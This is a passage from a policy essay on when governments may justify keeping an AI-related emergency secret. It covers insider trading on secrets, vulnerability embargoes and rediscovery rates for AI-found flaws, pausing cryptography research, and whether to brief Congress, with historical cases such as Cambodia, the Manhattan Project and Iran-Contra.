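Anyone who knows such a secret can make money from it. A banker who knows that his bank has just taken an emergency loan could sell his shares before the public finds out. Someone who learned in November 2026 that a warning about encryption was coming could have bet $10 million against bitcoin and been ahead by as much as $1.4 million at the low point on December 3. The Gorton and Ordoñez model has no stock market, so it leaves out this drawback of secrecy.

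The buyers in these trades lose, and the longer the secret lasts, the more people buy at the wrong price. An investor who unknowingly bought shares in a troubled bank may lose little if the rescue works, but if nobody can repair the flaw, the buyer owns something that the seller knew was damaged.

Profits can also affect how officials handle the secret. An official who has bet on a fall in the market has a reason to leak the news, while one who is still selling has a reason to argue for another week of silence. This may lead the government to tell as few people as possible, but if only its own officials know, nobody outside the government can check them. It would be better to record who knows and the hour they were told, and to let an independent regulator examine their trades afterwards.

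The government could also bar people who know the secret from trading, but a ban issued during the emergency can give the secret away. If an agency suddenly told its staff to stop trading bitcoin, they would know that the emergency involved bitcoin, and their friends might soon know too. A standing rule would reveal much less if it stopped everyone with access to such secrets from trading a long list of assets, whether or not there was an emergency.

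Unusual trading can also be a trigger for disclosure. If bets against a company or a currency suddenly multiply while the government is silent, the secret has probably leaked, though most of the public still doesn't know it. Staying silent would then mostly help the people who are already selling.

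## Does denying information to adversaries justify secrecy?

Secrecy keeps useful information from an adversary only if the adversary doesn't already have it and won't soon find it on its own. AI makes it riskier to assume an adversary won't find it, because a rival with a similar model may make the same discovery within months.

### What an adversary could learn

Sometimes the secret is a technique worth copying, such as a better way to train a model. Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, points out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that such a technique may fit in a single sentence. Researchers also take these techniques with them when they change employers. A secret this short is easy to steal, but hiding it from a rival that already uses it is useless.

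When the secret is a weakness that could be attacked, the case for secrecy depends on which adversary officials have in mind. A large intelligence service may know about a flaw that a criminal gang has never heard of. Google Project Zero (2019), a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, argues that anyone skilled enough to turn one of its bug reports into a reliable attack could usually have built a similar attack without the report. Less capable criminals wait for somebody to leak a finished attack. So if China already knows about a flaw, officials have a good reason to warn users, but not to publish working attack code.

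An adversary might also learn how the government gets its information, for example which of a thief's servers an agency can read. Officials often have a good case for hiding this, though acting on the information can reveal the method.

### The bombing of Cambodia

In March 1969, American B-52s began bombing North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia, which was officially neutral. Over 14 months, they dropped more than 100,000 tons of bombs. Official reports placed the targets in South Vietnam. Radar operators on the ground gave the crews the real coordinates and then destroyed the records.

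The North Vietnamese knew that someone was bombing them, and so did Cambodians who lived nearby. The secret was kept chiefly from Americans.

The Nixon administration had a diplomatic reason for not disclosing its bombing of Cambodia. The country's ruler, Prince Norodom Sihanouk, seemed willing to tolerate the raids as long as nobody announced them, and a public admission might have forced him to protest. Adversaries and allies sometimes ignore an act they know about unless they are pressed to respond. But this was a reason to decline to comment, which the administration could have done without falsifying records.

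The New York Times reported the bombing of Cambodia in May 1969, and the White House had the FBI tap the phones of officials and journalists to find the leak. Despite the report, Sihanouk restored diplomatic relations with Washington that summer. He lost power in March 1970, so secrecy was no longer needed to protect his position. The US government still did not admit to the raids until 1973, after a former Air Force major who had burned some of the records wrote to a senator.

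An AI emergency could produce a similar secret. Suppose the United States sabotages a foreign data center that is running a stolen model. American silence hides the sabotage from the operators if they blame a faulty software update. But if they publicly accuse the United States the next day, the silence mostly keeps Americans from knowing whether the accusation is true.

### How an embargo works

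Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* and a trial that began in July 2025, an embargo on a software flaw works as follows.

1. Project Zero sends the company a detailed description of the flaw.
2. Within about a week, it announces which company and product are affected, when it sent the report, and when the deadline falls. It gives no technical details.
3. The company has 90 days to release a repair, called a patch. If it does, Project Zero waits another 30 days so that users can install it, then publishes the details. A patch on day 47 means publication on day 77.
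4. If there is no patch by day 90, Project Zero publishes anyway, unless the company has promised one within 14 more days. In that case the details come out on day 120.
5. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company gets 7 days instead of 90, and an extension of at most 3 days.

The early announcement turns a deep secret into a shallow one. Willis (2025), who announced the trial for Project Zero, called the early announcement "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers." He wanted to alert firms that build products on the affected code and might otherwise be slow to pass on a patch.

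Project Zero's researchers had previously let companies choose the date for over a decade. Many repairs took more than six months, and some never came. Since the team introduced deadlines, companies have met them for about 95% of the flaws it has reported, counting extensions. In November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed six overdue flaws, five of them in Google's own Android software or Pixel phones.

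The deadline works because the company that would benefit from delay doesn't control it, whereas an agency that hides a weakness usually decides for itself when to reveal it.

### Telling some companies first

An embargo is harder to run fairly when many companies have to make repairs. In June 2017, Google's Project Zero told Intel and other chipmakers about flaws, later named Spectre and Meltdown, that could let a program read other programs' data, including passwords. Fixing them required changes to processors' built-in software, operating systems and cloud services. The companies kept the flaws secret for 216 days, the longest exception to its disclosure deadline that Project Zero lists.

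The big cloud companies had months to prepare for the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws. Many smaller ones found out only when the flaws became public in January 2018, and had to catch up while attackers could read the papers describing them. Intel had not told the US government's computer emergency team either, although the Wall Street Journal reported that it had told two Chinese companies, Lenovo and Alibaba. There is no public evidence that either passed the information to the Chinese government. If one had, a foreign intelligence service would have known for weeks or months about flaws that American civilian agencies could not defend against.

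By default, Google Project Zero does not share its vulnerability reports with third parties, because it has seen early sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. But a government that tells nobody early may leave power companies and hospitals with no time to prepare. A rule written in advance, such as telling either every operator above a certain size or none of them, would at least prevent officials from favoring companies they know well.

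The embargo also ended about a week early, because outsiders noticed unexplained changes to Linux, an open-source operating system, and worked out what they were for. At least two other teams had found Meltdown independently, although the flaw had been in Intel's chips for about two decades.

### How the US government decides

When a US agency finds a software flaw, it can tell the product's maker, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into other people's computers. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process governs that choice. Under the charter the White House published in 2017, ten bodies sit on the review board: the Departments of Defense, State, Justice, the Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the Office of Management and Budget. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department and also runs the secretariat.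 If the members can't agree, they vote. Each year, the board reconsiders every flaw it has withheld.

Every member of the board comes from the executive branch. Pindrop, a security company, reports that critics think the process leaves agencies ways to avoid it. One possible gap is that the charter lets confidentiality agreements with companies or foreign governments restrict what the board can disclose. If an AI company told the NSA about a flaw under such an agreement, the board might have fewer choices about disclosing it.

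Soghoian thinks the process favors secrecy and probably doesn't apply to attacks on the mathematics of encryption. If it doesn't apply, nothing required the board to consider the findings that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026. Soghoian wants people from outside the national security establishment to take part in such decisions.

Outsiders also can't check how long the government has held a flaw, but the government could record the date without revealing the flaw. Anthropic publishes hashes for flaws its models have found. Each hash is a string of characters computed from the flaw's details, and nobody can practically work backwards from it. Once the company publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that they haven't changed since it was published. The company's list had 7,349 entries on November 2, 2026.

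A government could publish a hash of its record on the day it decides to keep a secret. It would first have to add random characters to the record, because otherwise someone could guess a short secret such as "P-256 is weak," compute its hash and check for a match. The government would also need to publish the hash immediately. Anthropic takes the dates on its list from its own records, and some are earlier than the hashes.

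### How often others find the same flaw

A government that hides a flaw is relying on nobody else finding it. Two studies from 2017 used very different data to estimate how likely someone else is to find it.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, collected records of more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. Their first version, published three months earlier, gave higher figures for Chrome and Firefox because it counted some duplicate reports from the same person or from Google's automatic testing. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. That may be partly because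 nobody can rediscover a flaw in the current version of the software once the company has fixed it.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study, Ablon and Bogart used a private collection of about 200 software flaws and the methods for exploiting them. The data covered 2002 to 2016 and came from a supplier they did not name. According to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, the public still did not know about more than half of the flaws. CyberScoop reports that Ablon and Bogart found 0.87% had become public after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years.

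Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the second study measured how often a flaw became public, whereas critics of government secrecy worry about foreign agencies that find one and tell nobody. The study is therefore less reassuring than it looks for a government that wants to keep the flaws it finds secret. The first study has the same limitation, since spies don't report the flaws they find. Its higher rate may reflect the heavily searched software it covered, and it looked at flaws that people had reported, not ones they were trying to keep secret.

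### Rediscovery since AI began finding flaws

In the spring of 2026, maintainers of open-source software debated on a security mailing list whether embargoes still made sense. One suggested treating any flaw found with an AI model as already public, because someone else could ask a model the same question. Lang (2026), who works on encryption at the software company Red Hat, replied that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws before the embargoes ended. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Greg KH, 2026) reports that the same was happening with the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, within the few days it took to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that Samba was receiving more than one report for "maybe a third" of its valid security flaws.

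That is well above the 12.7% of 2017, but it is one developer's impression of one project. Other evidence points both ways.

| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench* | Whether ten cheaper models could find 95 flaws that AI had already found, when told which files to search | The best model found 65 in four tries; 11 to 16 escaped every model, depending on the setup |
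| *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) | Whether three models could find six flaws linked to Claude Mythos | The best model found three, in 5 of its 18 attempts; the other two found one and none |
| VulnCheck, a security company | How many of Anthropic's 26,153 findings carried the label "duplicate" | Two |

The result from Simecek and colleagues is probably too high for a rival starting from nothing, because a typical task pointed the models to about 900 lines of code. Still, the result suggests that a hint about where to look can give away much of a secret. VulnCheck's count is probably too low, because only about a tenth of the findings had reached Anthropic's public list by then and a company can't label a duplicate it doesn't know about.

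PentesterLab (2026) describes another experiment, in which Anthropic had AI agents look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents that coordinated found surprisingly different flaws from agents that worked alone.

These findings are compatible if there are very many flaws. Two searchers looking through millions of lines of obscure code will seldom find the same flaw, while dozens examining the Linux kernel often will. Widely used encryption is more like the kernel, because there are few methods and every capable laboratory knows which ones matter. Anthropic and OpenAI say they found their weaknesses "separately," but don't say whether they found the same ones. However, a flaw in the mathematics may be much harder to find than a software bug, in which case fewer laboratories will have a model that can find one.

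Embargoes may still be useful even if rediscovery is more common. Bagnall notes that AI also makes it easier to turn a patch into an attack, so it helps if everyone patches at once. Repairs are also slow. By November 2026, Anthropic had told maintainers about 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629. Attackers have not rushed to use the flaws AI finds. CyberScoop reports that they had exploited 14 of the 1,061 such flaws that VulnCheck identified in the first half of the year, about the same proportion as for flaws in general.

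### How quickly a secret loses its value

A simple model shows how much the rate of rediscovery matters. Suppose a rival is equally likely to find the secret in any week, however long it has been looking. If it needs an average time T, the chance that it has found the secret by time t is

1 − e^(−t/T),

where e is about 2.718. A rate of 5.7% a year corresponds to an average of about 17 years. The table compares that with a rival who needs six months on average, and with three such rivals working independently.

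| Time since the government found the secret | 5.7% a year | One rival, six months on average | Three such rivals (chance that at least one has it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.5% | 15% | 39% |
| 3 months | 1.5% | 39% | 78% |
| 6 months | 2.9% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 year | 5.7% | 86% | More than 99% |

At the slow rate of rediscovery in the 2017 figures, a government that keeps a discovery secret for three months loses almost none of its advantage, and even after 12 years there is about an even chance that nobody else knows. If one rival would take six months on average to make the same discovery, the chance is even after about four months. Officials who rely on the 2017 figures could easily keep an AI discovery secret long after a rival has made it too.

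A constant discovery rate is only an approximation. At that rate, outsiders would have found 56% of RAND's flaws after 14 years, but they had found 40%. One likely reason is that people find the easy flaws first.

AI may instead make the rate jump. Suppose a rival can't find the weakness without a sufficiently good model, will get one in five months, and will then need about a month. It still takes six months on average, but the chance that it has found the weakness after three months is close to zero, rather than the 39% implied by a constant rate. After eight months, it has almost certainly found it. Officials should therefore ask when rivals will have a comparable model and whether they can rent one. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards so that their own models won't help people develop such attacks, but those safeguards don't affect models built elsewhere.

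### Should the research itself stop?

A government that fears a discovery can restrict what people publish or ask them to stop looking. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Experts may need time to assess a discovery and prepare repairs before it becomes public. But people trust an encryption method because many researchers have tried to break it and failed, so slowing the research would give them less reason to trust it. Goldwasser also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies.

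Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has a commercial interest in the subject. But the argument is strong if rivals are close behind. In the example with one six-month rival, if American researchers stop looking for six months, the rival has a 63% chance of finding the weakness in that time.

The case for a pause is stronger if a rival can steal the work. The rival might copy in an afternoon a discovery that would take its own scientists six months, but it can't steal research that hasn't been done. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, notes that the AI companies are responsible for their own security, and cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers. As long as they are vulnerable, a foreign government might steal any new result they store.

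Denying information to adversaries could justify pausing work until the companies have moved it to better-protected computers. It is a weaker reason to hide the pause from the public, since a spy who has broken into a company can read its files whether or not a newspaper has reported the pause. The report might tell other spies which company to target, though they probably already know that leading AI companies are worth the effort.

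Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to their findings and tightened security around their most capable models. These measures protect the discovery while letting a few people study it, which is compatible with Goldwasser's view.

### When the secret belongs to a company

A company may also ask officials to keep quiet in order to protect its business. In April 2026, Toner told senators that companies must not use intellectual property concerns as an excuse to withhold information that would help people understand and reduce the risks of AI.

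Toner's main point is that the information companies most need to protect is mostly not the information the public most needs. Competitors would benefit from a model's weights, training methods or training data, or from the company's chip designs. To judge the risks, outsiders need to know things such as the results of safety tests, the goals the company trains its models to pursue, why it thinks its precautions are good enough, and how much of its research it has handed over to AI.

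Toner suggests limiting the audience for information that really is sensitive. Companies could send test results on cyberattacks or biological weapons directly to the government. An independent auditor could examine other material on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. These are proposals for routine oversight, but they would also work in an emergency if the company had already agreed on the auditor and the government had a secure channel.

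Toner also reminds senators that spies could already steal a company's secrets from its own computers. The added risk of giving the government a copy therefore depends on where the government keeps it. A classified system might be safer than the company's own, but posting the secret on a public website would reveal it to everyone.

If someone steals a company's model, the training methods may deserve protection, but the theft itself is not a trade secret. The company can withhold those methods and still tell hospitals what kinds of attack the stolen model can carry out.

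## Can any of these reasons justify keeping legislators uninformed?

Officials can sometimes justify acting before they tell congressional leaders, but they can seldom justify waiting more than a day or two afterwards. A closed briefing doesn't alert thieves or start a bank run, so a reason for keeping something from the public applies to legislators only if telling them would leak the secret, delay the response or help someone obstruct it.

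### Which branch leaks more?

The usual reason for not telling legislators is that they might leak. President Trump gave this reason after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026, telling reporters that "Congress has a tendency to leak" (OPB, *Top Republicans praise Venezuela operation as some lawmakers question legal authority*, 2026). Legislators do leak, but there is little good evidence that they leak more than officials do.

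In April 1986 Dave Durenberger, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said executive branch officials were largely to blame for security leaks (Engelberg 1986, *Senator Attacks Secrecy Breaches*). His committee's staff had to speak to reporters on the record or refer the question to a press officer. He said the executive branch seemed to have no such system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Administration Security Leaks Criticized*. Durenberger was defending his own committee, but he was also criticizing a president from his own party.

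A year later, Congress investigated the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold missiles to Iran and spent some of the profits on the contras, rebels in Nicaragua. The Republicans who dissented from the final report, including Cheney and Broomfield, thought the officials had been right to fear leaks. But even they complained in their *Minority Report* of secrets "coming out of both Congress and the executive branch."

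These are accusations, and counting leaks doesn't show who was responsible, because news stories rarely name their sources. In 2017, for example, a Senate committee examined 125 articles containing leaks from the first months of the Trump administration, about one a day, according to The Washington Times (2017).

Leaks can be hard to count by branch, because even investigating a single leak may not show which branch it came from. While Reagan was president, the Washington Post reported that he had approved covert action against Manuel Noriega, Panama's ruler. A White House aide said this proved that nobody could tell Congress anything. The two senior senators on the intelligence committee replied that reporters had been asking them about the plan before the committee was briefed. According to Time, the Post's editors said they had pieced the story together from sources in both branches.

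Even a perfect count of leaks from each branch could be misleading. Far more people know secrets in the executive branch than in Congress, so the executive branch could produce most of the leaks even if each official were more discreet than each legislator. To decide whether to brief eight leaders, officials need to know how likely each person is to talk.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, gives a rough leak rate for people on the executive side. Its investigators handled more than 1,500 cases in which someone passed on classified information without permission, mostly through carelessness, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). The project employed about 120,000 people in February 1945. If the cases occurred over roughly two years, the rate was about 0.05% per person per month. However, most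 of those workers didn't know they were building a bomb, and the investigators can't have found every leak.

### The risk of telling eight more people

Suppose 500 officials and company staff already know about an AI emergency, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given month. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them leaks that month is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39.4%. The table shows how that chance changes when the government also tells people in Congress. The last row adds 31 committee members and 60 staff. According to the 1980s article *Congress Is Crippling the CIA*, that is how many learned of planned covert operations at the time.

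| Who in Congress is told | Total risk if each has a 0.1% chance of leaking | Total risk if each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| Eight leaders | 39.8% | 59.8% |
| 31 members and 60 staff | 44.6% | 99.4% |

If the leaders are as discreet as everyone else, telling them adds less than half a percentage point to the chance of a leak. The argument for telling nobody in Congress depends on a leader being many times more likely to leak than an official (50 times more likely in the right-hand column).

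The number of people who already know also matters. If only 20 do, the risk of a leak without telling Congress is 2.0%. Telling eight discreet leaders would raise it to 2.8%, but telling eight who each have a 5% chance of leaking would raise it to 35%. An agency that has told almost nobody therefore has a better argument for keeping legislators uninformed than one that has already told 500 people. In an AI emergency, the company's engineers and lawyers and several agencies will often know before any legislator does.

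How long the secret must be kept also matters. If the risk is spread evenly over the month, a group of 500 people has a 3.3% chance of leaking within two days. Adding eight leaders from the right-hand column raises that to 5.9%. But people may be most tempted to talk just after they hear the news, so the added risk could be higher.

John Norton Moore, a law professor whose essays Cheney and colleagues attached to their report, warned of a "multiplier effect," because briefing legislators also means informing the officials who handle relations with Congress. That is true, but if each of eight discreet leaders brought in two more discreet people, the total risk of a leak would still be only 40.8%.

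### Leaders who knew about the bomb and bin Laden

In 1944 the Roosevelt administration needed more money for the atomic bomb than it could quietly take from other military funds. Officials told seven or eight legislators about the project and asked them to hide $800 million in a spending bill under the heading "expediting production" and to discourage questions. The New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, who investigated the episode, describes it in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

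One of those legislators told a reporter. The Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, later recalled seeing the two men talking and his colleague looking guilty. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American wouldn't write about it, and the reporter didn't.

The secret had to be kept for about 18 months after the 1944 briefings. One leak among seven or eight people in that time is roughly 0.7% per person per month, well above 0.1% but well below 5%. Adding eight leaders who leak at that rate would raise the total risk in the example from 39.4% to about 43%. This estimate rests on one remembered conversation, which is very little evidence, and a reporter today might not keep quiet.

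The most damaging leaks came from inside the project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, passed the Soviet Union a substantial part of the technical knowledge behind the bomb, and David Greenglass, an Army sergeant at Los Alamos, helped other spies obtain secrets from the laboratory. Investigators learned of the spying there only after the war, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*.

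Officials told those few leaders because they needed Congress's money. A government that asks an AI company to pause its research doesn't need an appropriation, so it has less reason to tell anyone.

The Obama administration briefed legislators months before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011. Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, knew from early January, and officials also briefed his committee's staff director several times, according to Fox News' *Top Lawmakers Kept in the Loop on UBL from Day One*. Dianne Feinstein, his counterpart in the Senate, had known about the suspected compound since December, the Associated Press (2011) reported, and none of the three gave the secret away.

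This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out the pessimistic assumption. If each of those three people had a 5% chance of leaking each month, there would be about a 54% chance that all three kept quiet for four months. The case does show that officials can include a few legislators, and even an aide, in a very small circle.

Fear of a leak may still have affected the timing of the raid. The blog emptywheel (2011) quotes a news report that officials chose that night largely because too many people in the government knew the plan. They responded to the growing risk by acting sooner.

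### When there is no time to call

Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a second reason for not telling Congress about the Venezuela raid. He called it a "trigger-based mission" that depended on conditions officials had to check night after night. He said they could hardly phone legislators to say that something might happen in the next 15 days, according to Newsday (2026).

House Speaker Mike Johnson added that even gathering the Gang of Eight during the December holiday "would have set off alerts," according to The Washington Times (2026). Trump gave the final order for the raid at 10:46 p.m., and Rubio called Johnson about five hours later, at 4 a.m.

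Five hours is a short delay, and troops were in danger for much of it. But Rubio also said that officials had planned the operation for months, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. His reason explains why officials didn't call eight legislators every night, but not why they didn't brief them once in December on what the President might order. The bin Laden raid also depended on unpredictable conditions, yet Rogers and Feinstein knew about the target months ahead. Officials can also avoid a conspicuous meeting by visiting leaders one at a time or using secure phones.

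Trump had apparently made up his mind weeks before the raid. According to *Republicans largely back Trump on Venezuela action, Democrats decry it as unjustified*, an ABC News report carried by The Pulse of NH, he indicated then that he wouldn't brief lawmakers before any land operation because they would leak. A decision about any land operation can't have depended on the weather or on who was in Washington that night.

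The New York Times and the Washington Post still learned of the raid shortly before it began and held their stories to protect the troops, according to two people quoted in Semafor's *News organizations held off on reporting Venezuela raid* (2026). ScheerPost (2026) reports that the papers replied that they "did not have verified details." If the administration really told nobody in Congress, whatever the papers knew must have originated outside Congress.

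Prosecutors also allege that a soldier who helped plan the operation bet about $33,000 on it in an online prediction market, starting a week beforehand, and made about $410,000 (Justice Department, *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit From Prediction Market Bets*). If the allegations are true, someone inside the operation was using the secret for profit while the Speaker of the House knew nothing about it.

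Some Democrats made a more serious complaint than late notice. Representative Seth Moulton said lawmakers had asked in earlier briefings whether the administration planned to invade or wanted regime change, and officials had said no, according to Arab News. The administration described the raid as a law enforcement operation with military support, Scripps News reports, which may be how it would reconcile the raid with those answers. But if officials knew their answers were misleading, the need for speed doesn't excuse them. An official who can't discuss a plan can decline to answer, so that legislators at least know there is something they aren't being told, which makes the secret shallow rather than deep.

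Lack of time is a better reason in some AI emergencies than it was in Venezuela. If a thief will finish copying a model's weights in under six hours, the agency should cut the connection without waiting to reach a senator on a secure phone. But another official can start making the calls while an engineer cuts the connection, and the agency can act even if nobody answers, because the law on covert action requires only notice. Officials who cite lack of time should therefore be able to reach the leaders the same day.

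### Obstruction or oversight?

Michael DeWine, a Republican congressman who sat on the Iran-Contra committee, thought that telling legislators about an operation gave each of them the power to stop it. In *Congress Is Crippling the CIA*, he said that any legislator who disliked an operation could "appoint himself or herself to stop it" just by calling a reporter.

A legislator who leaked an operation to stop it would be sabotaging it, and officials are entitled to worry about that. But a legislator can also object in private, ask the President to reconsider, or vote against the money. Officials may find these responses just as inconvenient as a leak, but legislators are notified so that they can respond in these ways. In the Iran-Contra affair, officials said they kept the operation secret because they feared leaks, but they also had strong reasons to fear objections.

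Israel shipped the first American-made missiles to Iran in August and September 1985, with President Reagan's approval, in the hope that Iran would get American hostages in Lebanon released. The President signed a formal finding authorizing direct American sales on January 17, 1986, and decided not to report it to Congress. The Secretaries of State and Defense had repeatedly opposed the sales. If the administration had told the intelligence committees, they would probably have objected too, according to *Excerpts of the Report of Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1987).

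John Poindexter, the national security adviser, and Oliver North, who ran the operations from the White House, said they had feared leaks. The committees did not accept this as an excuse. The two men had also hidden parts of the operations from the Secretary of State, and Poindexter had wanted to keep the President's chief of staff from learning about the fundraising in case he told the press. By North's own account, the Soviet, Cuban and Nicaraguan press knew about the secret aid to the contras. Poindexter testified that he had destroyed an earlier finding because it would have embarrassed the President. The committees concluded that staff had feared "a storm of outrage."

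The dissenting Republicans thought this was unfair. They accepted that there had been too much secrecy, but blamed it on a long political fight with Congress and a legitimate fear of leaks. They also thought the administration was right to stay quiet in early November 1986, after a Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales, because more hostages might still have been released. Moore noted that the Carter administration had spent months planning its own attempt to rescue hostages in Iran without reporting it to Congress.

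Danger to hostages is a good reason for silence on the night of a rescue, and perhaps while a particular release is being arranged, but a poor reason for hiding a policy for more than nine months after the President signed the finding. The Iranians knew about the missiles from the start, and the story came out in Lebanon. A closed briefing in Washington would have told the other side nothing new, but it would have informed the people who might have stopped the sales.

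In an AI emergency, it is also useful to ask whether a legislator could upset the plan without telling anyone outside the government. If so, officials who keep legislators uninformed are probably trying to avoid an argument. Suppose a senator hears that the NSA wants an AI company to stop its encryption research and tells the President that the pause will help China more than the United States. Raising that objection is part of a senator's job, and it requires knowing about the plan. If the senator warns the company's investors instead, the executive has a legitimate complaint about that senator's conduct, but it can still inform other leaders.

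Executives also claim a constitutional right to delay. The Iran-Contra minority argued that the Constitution makes the President the country's leader, or "sole organ," in foreign policy (draft report quoted in Raul, 1987, *Declassification of Report/House Minority*). Moore argues that Congress can't pass a statute removing a power the Constitution gives the President, and that what counts as "timely" notice should depend on the reason for secrecy, not on a fixed number of days. The reply is that the Constitution also gives Congress powers over these matters, especially over spending, and Congress can't use them on a policy it doesn't know exists. The Iran-Contra majority added that the President must see that the laws are faithfully executed, including laws that require notice. The executive's argument is strongest for a brief military operation abroad and much weaker for hiding a request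 that an American company stop its research.

### A breach the FBI had to report

While the argument over Venezuela was still fresh, the FBI told Congress about a secret investigation into unusual activity on a system that stores surveillance records. The investigation had begun on February 17, 2026. Intruders, whom some news reports linked to China, had probably exposed the phone numbers of people the FBI was monitoring, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers* (2026). Foreign spies could use the numbers to work out which of their contacts the FBI was watching.

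A 2014 law requires agencies to tell Congress about a major security incident within seven days of having "a reasonable basis to conclude" that one has occurred (quoted in Fox News, 2026). On March 4, the FBI first told lawmakers about suspicious activity, and on March 23, senior Justice Department officials decided that it was a major incident, according to TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a 'Major Incident'*. A fuller notice followed about a week later.

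So under a seven-day rule, the first notice came after 15 days and a fuller one after about six weeks. Investigators may have needed that time to learn how bad the breach was. But the rule let the department judge when the seven days began, which a rule that counts from detection would not.

The Associated Press obtained the first notice within days, according to Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the 'Sophisticated' Hack of Its Surveillance System* (2026), and Bloomberg soon reviewed the second, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026). This gives some support to Trump's complaint, although an official could have supplied the copies. The leaks may have confirmed to the intruders that the FBI had detected the intrusion, but by March 4 the bureau had had more than two weeks to respond.

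An agency should assume that a written notice to whole committees may become public, and leave out anything that would still help the intruder. It can give those details to a few leaders in person. The FBI's notice was useful even without complete secrecy. The Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee said his panel was working with CISA to assess the breach, and the committee's senior Democrat publicly criticized the administration's cyber defenses.

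The 2014 law is about protecting government computer systems, so a theft from an AI company's own data center probably wouldn't trigger it.

### What can a leader do with a secret?

Edmondson says in the Statecraft interview that an hour before one of the 1944 briefings, an official phoned a senator and told him not to tell even his staff where he was going. Senator Elmer Thomas wrote in his account of the meetings that he had never heard of fission. A leader who knows that little can't judge whether the project will work or whether the secrecy is necessary.

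An AI discovery could leave today's leaders just as dependent on the people briefing them. This is Sagar's objection in its simplest form. A senator who is told that a model has weakened elliptic-curve cryptography, but isn't allowed to ask a cryptographer about it, has little choice but to accept what officials say. Officials can later say that Congress knew, while the senator, still sworn to secrecy, can't explain how little the briefing contained.

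Such a briefing can still do some good. A leader doesn't need to understand the mathematics to ask when the agency found the weakness, which law it is relying on and when the secrecy will end. The answers also create a record. The Congressional Iran-Contra committees pointed out that knowingly lying to Congress is a felony, so officials who answer take a risk they would avoid by staying silent. A leader who objects in private may also change the President's mind, though nobody outside will be able to tell whether that happened.

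Leaders would ask much better questions if each could bring one aide with a security clearance and some technical knowledge. If the leaders and aides were all as discreet as the officials in the earlier example, adding the aides would raise the total risk of a leak from 39.8% to 40.3%. Rogers's staff director knew about the bin Laden operation for months, so even the most sensitive secrets don't require excluding aides.

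Telling legislators too little may cause leaks. After the 2020 strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Senator Mike Lee was so dissatisfied with the briefing that he walked out and described it to television cameras, though he revealed no classified information. Edmondson thinks lawmakers often talk because they feel they haven't heard the whole story and want to force officials to tell them more.

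The War Department faced this problem in February 1945. Albert Engel, a Republican congressman on the subcommittee that funded the military, had heard rumors of waste at the atomic sites and threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, tried to reassure Engel and two colleagues, but told them he did not know the nature of the project himself. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Patterson (1945) then recommended showing Engel the rough cost of the land, housing and roads, and letting a few trusted legislators visit the main sites. Engel and a handful of others eventually toured Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee. An agency hiding an AI discovery could similarly give a suspicious committee the dates, the legal basis and the names of the companies while withholding the method.

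## What does secrecy cost?

The best survey evidence suggests that Americans are willing to forgive a secret operation that works. The larger harms of secrecy are harder to measure in a survey. People who could spot a mistake or protect themselves don't know that they need to, and the few officials who know the facts can use them for purposes the public never agreed to.

### Would the public forgive a secret?

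Rachel Myrick's *Why So Secretive* (2020) reports three online experiments from November 2018, each with about 1,000 American adults. Each person read about two invented crises abroad, such as a dictator torturing his people while rebels tried to overthrow him. The US government responded to both, for example by sending the rebels weapons, but it told the American public about one operation and kept the other completely secret. People rated the government's actions from 1 (disapprove strongly) to 7 (approve strongly), then rated them again after learning whether each operation had succeeded.

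In the second experiment, some people were told that more than 80% of the public opposed getting involved. In the third, people given the secret version were also told that military experts agreed secrecy would not affect the outcome. The table shows by how many points secrecy and success raised or lowered the average rating.

| Experiment | Secrecy, before people knew the outcome | Secrecy, after they knew it | Success |
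|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic version | −0.59 | −0.18 | +1.20 |
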